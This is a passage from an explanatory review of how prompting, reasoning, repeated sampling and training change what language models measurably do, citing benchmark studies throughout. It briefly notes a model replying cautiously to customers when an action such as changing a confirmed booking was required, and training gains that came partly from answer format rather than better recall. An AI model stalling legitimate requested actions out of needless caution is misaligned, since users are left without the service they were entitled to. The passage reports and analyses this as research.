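Worked examples have lost more of their usefulness. With human-written solutions in the prompt, Mathstral never got above 74.2%, almost 10 points below its score with the problem alone. Pushkin and colleagues say that Qwen got at most 83.4% with such examples, but their results include 87.6%, only a point below its score with the problem alone. When the examples were instead solutions that each model had written after "Let's think step by step", accuracy rose to as much as 91.6% for Qwen and 84.4% for Llama. The researchers conclude that human-written examples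 force a model into an unfamiliar style, which distracts it from the problem. Developers often report scores obtained with human-written examples, which for a model like Mathstral understate the accuracy a user gets by just asking.

### What happens when reasoning is switched off

Ma and Hewitt tested four models that had learned to reason in post-training. The questions came from competition maths (MATH), trivia (TriviaQA) and real Google searches (Natural Questions). The models could not use search, so they had to answer the factual questions from memory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the space for the model's thinking left empty, then with its default reasoning, and finally with default reasoning plus a request to "think step-by-step". Ma and Hewitt did not test GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

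| Model | MATH | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.9 / 80.9 / 80.4 | 45.2 / 60.1 / 61.2 | 24.6 / 30.7 / 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 71.6 / 85.8 / 84.8 | 41.4 / 55.1 / 56.1 | 23.1 / 28.0 / 28.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.5 / 64.9 / 64.3 | 11.8 / 12.7 / 12.8 | 6.8 / 7.4 / 7.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | – / 90.4 / 91.6 | – / 90.8 / 91.5 | – / 57.0 / 58.1 |

GPT-OSS-20B scored 55 points lower on MATH when its reasoning was removed, while explicitly asking it to reason changed its score by half a point. The model still depends heavily on writing out steps, and the elicitation gap is near zero only because the model now writes them out by default.

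The 55 points may overstate that dependence. A model trained to think has had little training in answering without thinking, so it may do worse at this than a model trained to answer directly. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored no lower on MATH when its thinking was empty, perhaps because it wrote the steps in its answer instead.

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of newer models, using data from May 2026 on seven benchmarks. The three work for Lenovo, which sells hardware for running such models. They score the benefit of reasoning relative to the extra text it requires:

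score = accuracy gain in points / (tokens generated with reasoning / tokens generated without).

A gain of 5 points for five times as much text gives a score of 1. Competition maths had the highest average score, and programming and instruction-following also averaged above 1. Scores were low on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on GPQA, the difficult science test. Wani and colleagues conclude that reasoning is worth the extra text when each step depends on the one before, but improves results little when the task is mainly recalling knowledge.

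This resembles the 2024 pattern, but the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of task type. A strong non-reasoning model leaves little room for improvement, which also lowers the score. The two versions of a closed-weight model may differ in more than their reasoning. GPQA also tests more than recall. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that reasoning models benefited a lot on GPQA's physics questions but lagged in chemistry and biology, even though they generated more text on chemistry.

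More reasoning also brings diminishing returns. Raising GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort added 0.3 points to its GPQA score, while the model generated about 1.7 times as much text, judging by the scores that Wani and colleagues report. In some other cases, more effort lowered accuracy.

### Asking for reasoning on factual questions

Models trained to reason on maths and code may reason well by default only on those subjects, so asking them to reason might help on others. Ma and Hewitt found that asking raised scores in all eight combinations of model and factual dataset, by an average of 0.8 points, and that four of the gains were statistically significant. On MATH, three of the four models did slightly worse when asked. They conclude that, by default, reasoning models don't do their best reasoning when they need to recall a fact.

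GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this account. The request raised its MATH score by 1.2 points, a significant gain and a larger one than on either factual dataset. The evidence that the gap has moved from maths to recall therefore comes only from the three smaller models, and the remaining gap is small. In those models, default reasoning already improves recall by an average of 6.9 points over no reasoning.

Sprague and colleagues found in 2024 that reasoning barely helped outside maths, symbolic tasks and logic, which appears to conflict with the benefit of default reasoning. One likely reason is that their models were prompted to reason, while Ma and Hewitt's had learned to do so in post-training. Similarly, WikiProfile showed that thinking made recall more consistent only in models trained to think. The question format may also matter, since many of Sprague and colleagues' datasets were multiple choice,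 and a model that only has to recognise the answer has less need to search its memory.

Prompting may achieve only part of the possible improvement. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, and its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It also gained 4.2 points on Natural Questions, which was not in the training data. Training can add ability as well as reveal it, so these gains don't directly measure what the model could already do. The trained model reasoned only slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, and where it corrected an earlier mistake, it often just named the right answer sooner.

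### Lost reasoning and lost format

A prompt that changes how a model reasons usually also changes the form of its reply, and scoring software may then miss a correct answer. When every unreadable reply scores zero,

measured accuracy = v × c,

where v is the share of replies with a readable answer and c is accuracy among those replies. A request to reason can lower the measured score by reducing v, even if c stays the same or rises.

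Pushkin and colleagues put one solved GSM8K problem in Qwen's prompt and looked for the final answer after four hash marks, where the dataset's own solutions put it. Measured accuracy was 3.0%. When they asked the model to state the final answer from each of its solutions as a single number, accuracy was 86.9%. Only 3.5% of the original replies had a readable answer, and about 86% of those answers were correct, so the low score was almost entirely due to format.

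With more examples, Qwen learned the format, and its score under the strict rule rose from 3.0% with one example to 81.1% with 16. But when the researchers asked for the final number separately, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 84.5% over the same range, so the rise in the strict score is not evidence that the examples taught the model to reason.

Accuracy among readable replies only roughly estimates what the model would score if every reply were readable, because the replies that follow the format may belong to easier problems. For Llama with one example, accuracy among readable replies was about 83%, but extracting the answers separately gave 78.0% for the full set.

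Ma and Hewitt's training results also mix the two effects. The share of TriviaQA answers that exactly matched a reference answer rose by 27.1 points. When another model first extracted a short answer from each response, the share that contained a reference answer rose by only 9.9 points. The training gave full reward for an exact match and half for an answer that only contained the right words. Much of the 27.1-point gain therefore came from more concise answers rather than better recall.

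### Reasoning prompts in a spatial test

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, described 100 simulated houses in words and asked 13 models about them, both directly and with an instruction to think step by step. *Viewpoint* tasks require the model to convert between fixed directions and what a person in the room would see to their left or right. *Graph* tasks require it to list, in JSON (a data format with strict rules), the objects and what contains them. The table shows how the instruction changed the English scores of seven models, in percentage points.

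| Model | Viewpoint tasks | Graph tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +32.4 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | +23.8 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +14.2 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4o | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −5.6 | −21.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −14.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15.6 | +1.1 |

Invalid JSON explains at least part of the drop in graph scores. The reasoning prompt lowered the share of replies in valid JSON for most models, and Mistral-7B's share fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. Pan and colleagues suggest that the reasoning used up the space the models needed for the JSON. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced valid JSON slightly more often when it reasoned, and its graph score also rose. Without scores for the valid replies alone, we can't tell whether reasoning also made the graphs less accurate. It may have made some of them more accurate, since the instruction that lowered Qwen3.5-Flash's graph score by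 almost 20 points raised its score on viewpoint tasks by 24.

The viewpoint results need a different explanation, because those answers are short. The score is the average of five tasks, one of which is a yes-or-no check that a model can pass by guessing. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered directly, it got 50% on this check and almost nothing on the other four tasks, for an average of 10.2%. With reasoning, its average rose by 32 points. A perfect result on the check would have added only 10 points, so at least 22 came from the other tasks. This is strong evidence that reasoning improved its handling of viewpoints.

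The loss for Qwen2.5-7B is less convincing. When it answered directly in English, it scored 90% on the yes-or-no check, which added 18 points to its average. In most other languages it scored between 0% and 3%. A model that could work out the rotations would be unlikely to fail so completely in translation, so in English it probably favoured an answer that happened to be right. Reasoning may have caused the 15.6-point drop by disrupting this guess rather than any spatial skill.

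### Worked examples in a planning test

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) also reports a mixed result. It tested four models on 50 sliding-tile puzzles, in which the player moves eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 grid until they are in order. The models couldn't use tools and had one attempt per puzzle. One prompt gave only the rules and asked for the list of moves. A chain-of-thought prompt asked for step-by-step thinking and included three solved examples that showed the board after every move. The last prompt showed the same three examples solved with a search method that estimates how far each possible move leaves the board from the goal.

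GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles when given only the rules, 22% with the chain-of-thought prompt and 30% with the search prompt. This model reasons by default, so the gains probably come more from the example solutions and the search method in the prompts than from the request to think. Both prompts include a way to keep track of the board, and the search prompt also supplies a strategy, so the gains don't show what the model could already do unaided.

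Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the same prompts made GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro worse, but this rests on very few solved puzzles. Gemini solved one puzzle with the rules alone and none with either longer prompt. GPT-5-mini solved four with the rules alone and between one and three with the longer prompts. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, particularly at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B solved nothing under any prompt, so its results can't show that the longer prompts harmed its planning, although the chain-of-thought prompt produced many replies with no list of moves to score.

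With both longer prompts, GPT-5-mini also declined to give a solution or asked for clarification much more often, a failure distinct from faulty reasoning or an unreadable answer. The prompts may have caused some confusion, since one of the search examples lists an illegal move as available. Telling whether the prompts made the model's planning worse would require a larger set of puzzles, corrected examples and a separate count of refusals.

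## Answers a model can give but rarely does

In the sliding-tile test, each model had one attempt per puzzle. A model that fails once may still succeed occasionally if given many attempts. Other answers are rare because the model favours a different kind of response. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compare it to a river, although they sometimes produce other metaphors.

### One success in a hundred attempts

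Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer is 1% with one attempt, about 10% with ten and 63% with 100. If the default condition is one attempt and the access condition is 100 attempts plus a checker, the elicitation gap is 62 percentage points.

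Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a larger batch of answers. If c of n sampled answers are correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, the standard estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The fraction is the share of groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With 10 answers, two of them correct, 56 of the 120 groups of three contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is about 53%. Putting 2/10 into the first formula gives 49%, because that formula doesn't correct for repeat draws. The estimates for rewordings needed the same correction.

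If 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate, p, is probably below about 0.3%, but it may still be above zero. This is consistent with the factual probe ranking first some answers that the model never produced in sampling.

As with rewordings, a 1% chance of a correct answer is useful mainly to someone who can check the answers. Without a way to check, taking the most common of 100 answers doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

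### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities. If it does, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve in any reasonable number of attempts. They tested open models on maths, programming and visual problems before and after the training, with up to 1,024 answers per problem.

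The trained models were well ahead on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes correct answers more frequent but adds no new kinds of reasoning. They also conclude that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

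In one experiment, researchers used three reinforcement-learning methods to train versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, then tested them on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256, in percent, for the base model and the trained versions.

| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
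|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

These figures support the claim about frequency better than the claim about narrowing. On Omni-MATH, training added 15 to 18 points with one attempt, and almost all of that advantage disappeared by 256 attempts. But the base model's lead over GRPO at 150 steps is only 0.8 points, or about seven problems, and Reinforce++ finished slightly ahead of the base model on both tests. Longer training produced the clearest narrowing, leaving GRPO 5 points behind the base model.

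Formatting probably accounts for some of the gap between base and trained models on a single attempt. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and report that without them the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical replies. A model that has learned the expected format in training scores higher on pass@1 even where its reasoning is no better.

The two models also solved largely the same problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a batch of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. The reduced variety of the trained model's output explains part of the loss. When the researchers raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k rose slightly but still trailed the base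 model's.

### Lucky guesses

A success within k attempts is weak evidence of ability when a guess can succeed. Someone guessing at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Guessing can also succeed on AIME problems, even though each answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, a random guesser would get about 64% of them right at least once, and a model that can rule out some of the numbers would do better.

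Yue and colleagues checked for this risk. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the AIME problems without reasoning and removed the ones it sometimes got right, which cut the set from 30 to 18. The pass@k curves kept the same general shape. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had solved seven, and at least one solution was valid in five of the six clear cases. The trained model had a valid solution in four out of six. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 rarest successes included a valid solution.

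Judging validity is harder than it appears from these counts. One of the AIME solutions printed as correct asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and writes 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel and it reaches the right answer, 73. A lenient reader might accept the solution because the method is sound, but a strict one would reject it.

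*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) argues that base models seem to catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning because some of their correct answers come from flawed reasoning. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, is calculated like pass@k but counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. If four of ten answers are right but only one of those has valid reasoning, pass@3 is 83% and CoT-Pass@3 is 30%.

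They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024 for the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH-500 and another competition set, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

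An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and making many attempts increases the chance of a judging error as well as a lucky solution. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions has a 63% chance of accepting at least one out of 100. Such errors would mostly help the base model, which still scored lower than the trained model. A judge that rejected valid but untidy reasoning would favour the trained model. Wen and colleagues had the judge check each solution several times, applied both lenient and strict voting rules, and read some of the hardest cases themselves. These checks reduce random errors but may leave a consistent preference for one style.

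They also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason correctly, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed attempts reach it 10% of the time. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning average 0.64 above that and flawed ones 0.16 below it, so training makes correct reasoning more frequent. But a flawed attempt that reaches the right answer also gets the full reward. In their training run, answers to easy problems became almost always right while a substantial share of the reasoning was still faulty.

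Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible, so checking the reasoning can't settle the dispute there. The disagreement is instead about how far the results generalise. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, another reinforcement-trained model, whose developers reported gains at up to 1,024 attempts and a lasting lead on recent programming problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Yue and colleagues' finding therefore holds for the models and training they tested, but may not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

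Testers can also account for lucky guesses by requiring a minimum success rate, as WikiProfile did. On a four-option question, a tester could require at least 35 correct answers in 100, which a random guesser would reach less than 2% of the time. This rule is too strict for problems that can't be solved by guessing. A model that writes a valid proof once in 100 attempts has shown that it can produce the proof, though not reliably.

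### How preference training narrows answers

A request for a joke or a story has many good answers, so such an answer's rarity is unrelated to its correctness. In one kind of post-training, developers collect people's ratings of model answers and train the model to produce answers that would earn high ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The trained model often draws on a much smaller set of answers, a problem called *mode collapse*.

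Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this to the raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. They model the reward for an answer as

reward = quality + α × log P_base(answer),

where P_base is the probability the base model gives the answer, and α measures how much raters favour the typical. If β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model, the ideal result of training is

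P(answer) ∝ P_base(answer)^γ × exp(quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally good answers, any α above zero makes the common ones more common. If the base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, γ = 3 changes them to 89%, 11% and 0.4%. A user would then need about 240 requests on average to see the third joke, instead of 10. Lowering the temperature over whole answers to a third would have the same effect.

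Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model they used to measure typicality. But typical wording may also be clearer, in which case some of the estimated bias is a reasonable preference for the better of two equally correct answers.

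The experiment also doesn't show how much of the lost variety this bias causes. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, emphasizes training objectives that concentrate probability on a narrow set of preferred responses, which could happen even with unbiased raters. Output can also be too varied, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) addresses both problems.

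### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. They argue that a model asked for a single joke gives the most typical one, but that asking for several with probabilities produces something close to the range the model learned from its original training text. The user can also ask for answers that each have a probability below 10%, and lowering this threshold increases the variety.

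The tests covered models from GPT-4.1 to DeepSeek R1 and compared prompting methods using the same total number of responses for each. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting, and human ratings rose by 25.7%. More capable models gained more, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

Models asked directly to name a US state kept answering California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for several states with probabilities, its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. The prompt supplied no state names, so the extra variety must have come from the model.

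It is less clear that the probabilities matter. A model that writes five jokes in one reply has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them, whether or not it gives probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for answers with probabilities works about as well as asking for all the answers without them, or worse. The study measured the percentage of possible answers covered, using simple questions with up to 100 answers each.

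| Model and place of the instruction | All answers | All answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user's prompt | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o, user's prompt | 92.8 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 76.3 | 77.6 |

The original Verbalized Sampling prompt puts its instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. Because of this placement, it does worse than a plain request in the user's message, by 3 points for Llama and 15 for GPT-4o. With the instruction in the same place, adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons. For GPT-4o, placement mattered more than adding probabilities.

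### How similar the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured the narrowing on requests people had sent to chatbots. They sampled 50 responses per request from each model, using 100 open-ended requests, and reported detailed results for 25 models. To compare two responses, they converted each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the cosine similarity of the lists. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

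One model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." With a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

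For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between responses to unrelated requests, though they offer it only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead examined pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Using the original responses, they found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8, depending on the method used to identify the ideas. The 61.2% is still two to three times as high, so the repetition is real, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

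Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and in 85% of those that offered a single metaphor. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of metaphors, rivers and weavers, but weaving accounted for only 3.3% of the original responses that Schaeffer and colleagues could check. The newer models therefore still favour one answer heavily on this topic, though it was among the least varied of the 12 that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

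Nobody has shown that people would give more varied answers than models. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human responses but dropped it because they suspected a language model had written most of them.

They then tested five rewordings of the request. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most language models would write and do something else. The poet prompt nearly tripled a measure of how many independent directions the embeddings vary in, from 44 to 120. The most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable responses to about 35% under the strongest prompts.

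The number of different ideas, counted so that rare ideas add little, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The model that labelled the ideas couldn't classify 39% to 45% of the reworded responses, up from 20%, so the count may have missed some new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the metaphors. The prompts clearly moved the models away from their most common idea, but there is only weak evidence that they brought out a wider range of ideas.

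### Solutions missing from ordinary stories

*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) reports that models never volunteered *non-causal* solutions, in which a problem goes away through divine intervention, through unexplained coincidence or for no reason. Shigemura wrote ten scenarios, such as a conflict between people or a shortage of time, and turned each into a request for a story and a request for practical advice. GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered each request five times, for a total of 300 responses.

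None of the 300 contained a non-causal solution. When Shigemura asked the models in separate trials to list such solutions, they did so in 80% to 87% of cases. He concludes that the models have learned this content and that their training suppresses it in ordinary use.

The count of zero is less surprising than it looks. Half the requests were for practical advice, and relying on a miracle is bad advice for someone with a deadline. The other half produced 150 stories. Even if those were all independent, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. They probably aren't fully independent, since each model wrote five stories from the same scenario and models tend to repeat themselves.

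The scoring also pushed the count down. Shigemura classified every response alone, scored doubtful cases as absent, and didn't count solutions that made sense by the story's own logic. If a wizard opened a locked door with a spell he had learned in an earlier scene, that might count as an ordinary causal solution, even though the spell is supernatural. Other annotators might not have reached zero with the same stories.

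The prompts were neutral, of the form "Write a short story about a character who faces an unexpected challenge." They allowed a supernatural ending but gave no reason to choose one. Writers generally avoid endings in which the problem vanishes, because readers find them unsatisfying, so a model that imitates competent fiction would rarely write one. The word *suppression* implies that something lowered the rate, but the study has no higher rate from human writers or base models for comparison.

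The direct requests can't fill this gap because they set a different task. A request to list examples of divine intervention names the idea, so the model needs to know what it is, while writing a story requires the model to choose an ending. The difference between 0% and 80% or more is therefore not an elicitation gap. It is closer to the difference between how often someone swears at work and how well they can list swear words when asked.

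Shigemura acknowledges that he had no second annotator and added the direct requests after the fact. He also notes that explicit permission, such as "you may include supernatural elements", might change the result. A natural next test would give models the same ten scenarios with no instruction, with permission, and with an instruction to use a non-causal ending. Several annotators could then score the stories without knowing which prompt produced them. If permission alone produced many non-causal endings, the prompt would have brought out an ability the models don't use by default. To show that post-training suppressed these endings, the test would also have to find that base models write them more often than post-trained models when given no instruction.

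## Failing to act on what the model knows

Some tasks have a best action at every step, unlike writing a story, which can end in many ways. In these tasks, a model can state the best action correctly and then take a different one. Researchers call this the *knowing-doing gap*. It matters most for *agents*, models that act repeatedly in a game, on a website or in a customer-service system, and see the result of each action before choosing the next.

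Wang (2026) points out in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* that without a reference for correct behaviour, it is hard to measure whether agents act on their stated reasoning. Researchers therefore mostly use small artificial worlds, where they can calculate the right action.

### Ten buttons and a rule for choosing

*LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026; first released April 2025) measured the gap with a *multi-armed bandit*, a decision-making test named after slot machines. The prompt describes a room with ten coloured buttons, each of which gives a reward that varies randomly around a fixed average. The model isn't told the averages and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. The best button so far is a safe choice, but an untried one may have a higher average.

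A standard rule called *UCB*, for upper confidence bound, balances the two by scoring each button. In the simplified form that the paper uses for its worked examples,

score = average reward so far + √(1 / number of presses).

The player presses the button with the highest score. In one example, green has averaged a reward of 0.54 over four presses and scores 1.04, while red has averaged 1.13 over three presses and scores 1.71, so red ranks above green. An unpressed button has an infinite score, so the player tries every button once before repeating any.

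The researchers told Gemma2 27B to write out the rule, calculate the scores and then act on them, all in one reply. It made 3,200 decisions over 64 games. The model counted as knowing what to do if its calculation put the right button on top, even if the exact numbers were slightly off. Each press was classed as *optimal* if it was on the button with the highest true score, *greedy* if it was on the best of the buttons already tried, and *other* if it was neither. The table gives percentages of all decisions.

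| The model's calculation | Greedy press | Optimal press | Other press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Wrong | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The model calculated correctly, and so knew what to do, about nine times in ten. (The paper gives the share as 87%, an appendix to its first version gives 89%, and the figures in the top row add up to 90%.) When its calculations were correct, it pressed the optimal button only 24% of the time and made a greedy choice 64% of the time.

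Under these definitions, a greedy press can differ from the optimal one only while some button is still untried, because once the model has tried them all, the best button it has tried is the best overall. So in most of its decisions, the model correctly worked out that it should press an untried button next, then pressed one it had already tried. In a related test with ten buttons, Gemma2 27B tried six or seven of them and rarely tried a new one after the first ten presses. Leaving a single button untried can make every later press greedy, so the 58% partly reflects how long the model repeated one mistake.

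In the car wash example, a correct task line was enough to guide the rest of the answer. Here the model wrote a correct calculation but still chose a different button, despite the prompt's instruction to follow the rule.

Greedy choices don't always lose much reward. With 20 buttons, the larger Gemma2 models lost less reward than UCB over 50 presses, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the game being short. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al., 2026) found that agents trained to imitate UCB outperformed it by sticking more closely to buttons that had given high rewards. The score for "doing" therefore measures how closely the model followed UCB rather than how well it played.

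### What training and forced exploration changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Gemma2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, with the rewards from the buttons as the training signal. The models wrote out their reasoning before each press. After training, both models earned rewards closer to those from always pressing the best button. The 2B model tried about 40% of the ten buttons before training and 12 percentage points more afterwards. When the researchers also rewarded it for trying each new button, it tried about 70%.

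The researchers measured the knowing-doing gap on the 27B model but report their main training results for the two smaller models, so wider exploration is indirect evidence about the gap. A model that explores more may have learned to act on its calculations, or it may just have learned to try new actions.

A simpler change, which required no training, was to have software make Gemma2 27B press every button once at the start of the game. The model then came close to UCB's results. It could choose well once it had information about every button, but it had been failing to try them all on its own.

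### Right facts, wrong action

In the bandit experiment, the evidence of what the model knew came from the same reply as its action. Li, Krishnan and Padman (October 2026) tested knowledge and action separately in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They collected 19,663 situations from simulated households, text games, customer service and other agent tasks. For each situation, they gave a system the goal, the history and a list of permitted actions, and asked it to choose the next action. In separate requests with the same history, they asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying.

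The researchers tested 17 fast systems. Fourteen are *System One models*, which give each listed option a probability in a single pass and write no text. The other three are ordinary language models with thinking turned off, and the researchers read the probabilities of the options from them in a similar way. They compared these systems with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model. The table shows results for four of the systems, in percent.

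| System | Situations with every fact right | Wrong actions when every fact was right | Wrong actions when a fact was wrong | Share of all wrong actions that came with every fact right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 83.3 | 20.8 | 38.1 | 73.1 |
| Clef-27B | 83.3 | 20.4 | 32.2 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.8 | 17.2 | 32.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.3 | 10.5 | 29.9 | 85.2 |

The third column measures the gap better than the last one. Even with every fact right, the six most accurate systems chose wrongly in 10% to 21% of situations. Li and colleagues emphasise the last column, which shows that 73% to 85% of these systems' wrong actions came with every fact right. That share tended to be higher in more accurate systems, but a system that reads almost everything correctly will make most of its errors after reading correctly, whatever their cause. GPT-6.1 got every fact right in 94% of situations,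 so if misreading had no effect on its choices, about 94% of its errors would come with every fact right. The actual figure is 85%, because a misread fact nearly tripled its error rate.

Some of those choices were as good as the ones in the answer key. The researchers calculated the consequences of GPT-6.1's errors in three simulators. Among the errors it made after reading correctly, the chosen action was as good as the key's in 34% of cases in the household simulator and 96% in a cooking game. In customer service, GPT-6.1 often replied to the customer when the key called for an action, such as changing a booking that the customer had just confirmed. This extra caution counted as an error because the key came from conversations that had ended successfully.

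The remaining errors do not look random. The 14 better fast systems all had every fact right but chose wrongly in the same 141 situations. If each system's errors had been scattered at random, there would have been no such situations. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in only 40% of the 141. Something about these situations makes them hard, although a flaw in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

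The clearest failures came when the researchers edited one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but they switched to the newly required action in only 22% to 57% of 83 matched cases, depending on the system.

### Why knowing the facts was not enough

If a model answers questions about a situation correctly but then acts wrongly, the testers may only have asked about the wrong facts. To rule this out, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which the facts they asked about determine the right action. Each situation comes with an ordered list of four rules. The right action is the one given by the first rule whose condition holds, or a default action if none holds. The history establishes the four facts that the rules depend on, along with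 four irrelevant ones. The table shows the percentage of correct actions with different information in the prompt.

| System | History only | Facts without the history | History plus relevant facts | History plus irrelevant facts | History plus the system's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1 | 100 | 97.4 | 75.1 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7 | 99.4 | 96.7 | 70.5 | 95.5 |

#### Combining facts

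JEV and Qwen could separately find the facts in the history and apply the rules to a list of facts, but their accuracy fell by about 20 points when they had to do both at once. Half of JEV's errors came from skipping a rule that applied and using a later one that also applied. Moving the decisive evidence to the end of the history helped, but only summarizing the facts in one place brought accuracy close to what it was with the facts alone.

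The summary could consist of the system's own earlier answers. Adding them raised JEV's accuracy by 17.7 points without supplying new facts, so this is an elicitation gap. The testers helped by choosing which questions to ask. When a short program applied the rules to JEV's answers, accuracy reached 99.6%, but the program was then making the decision.

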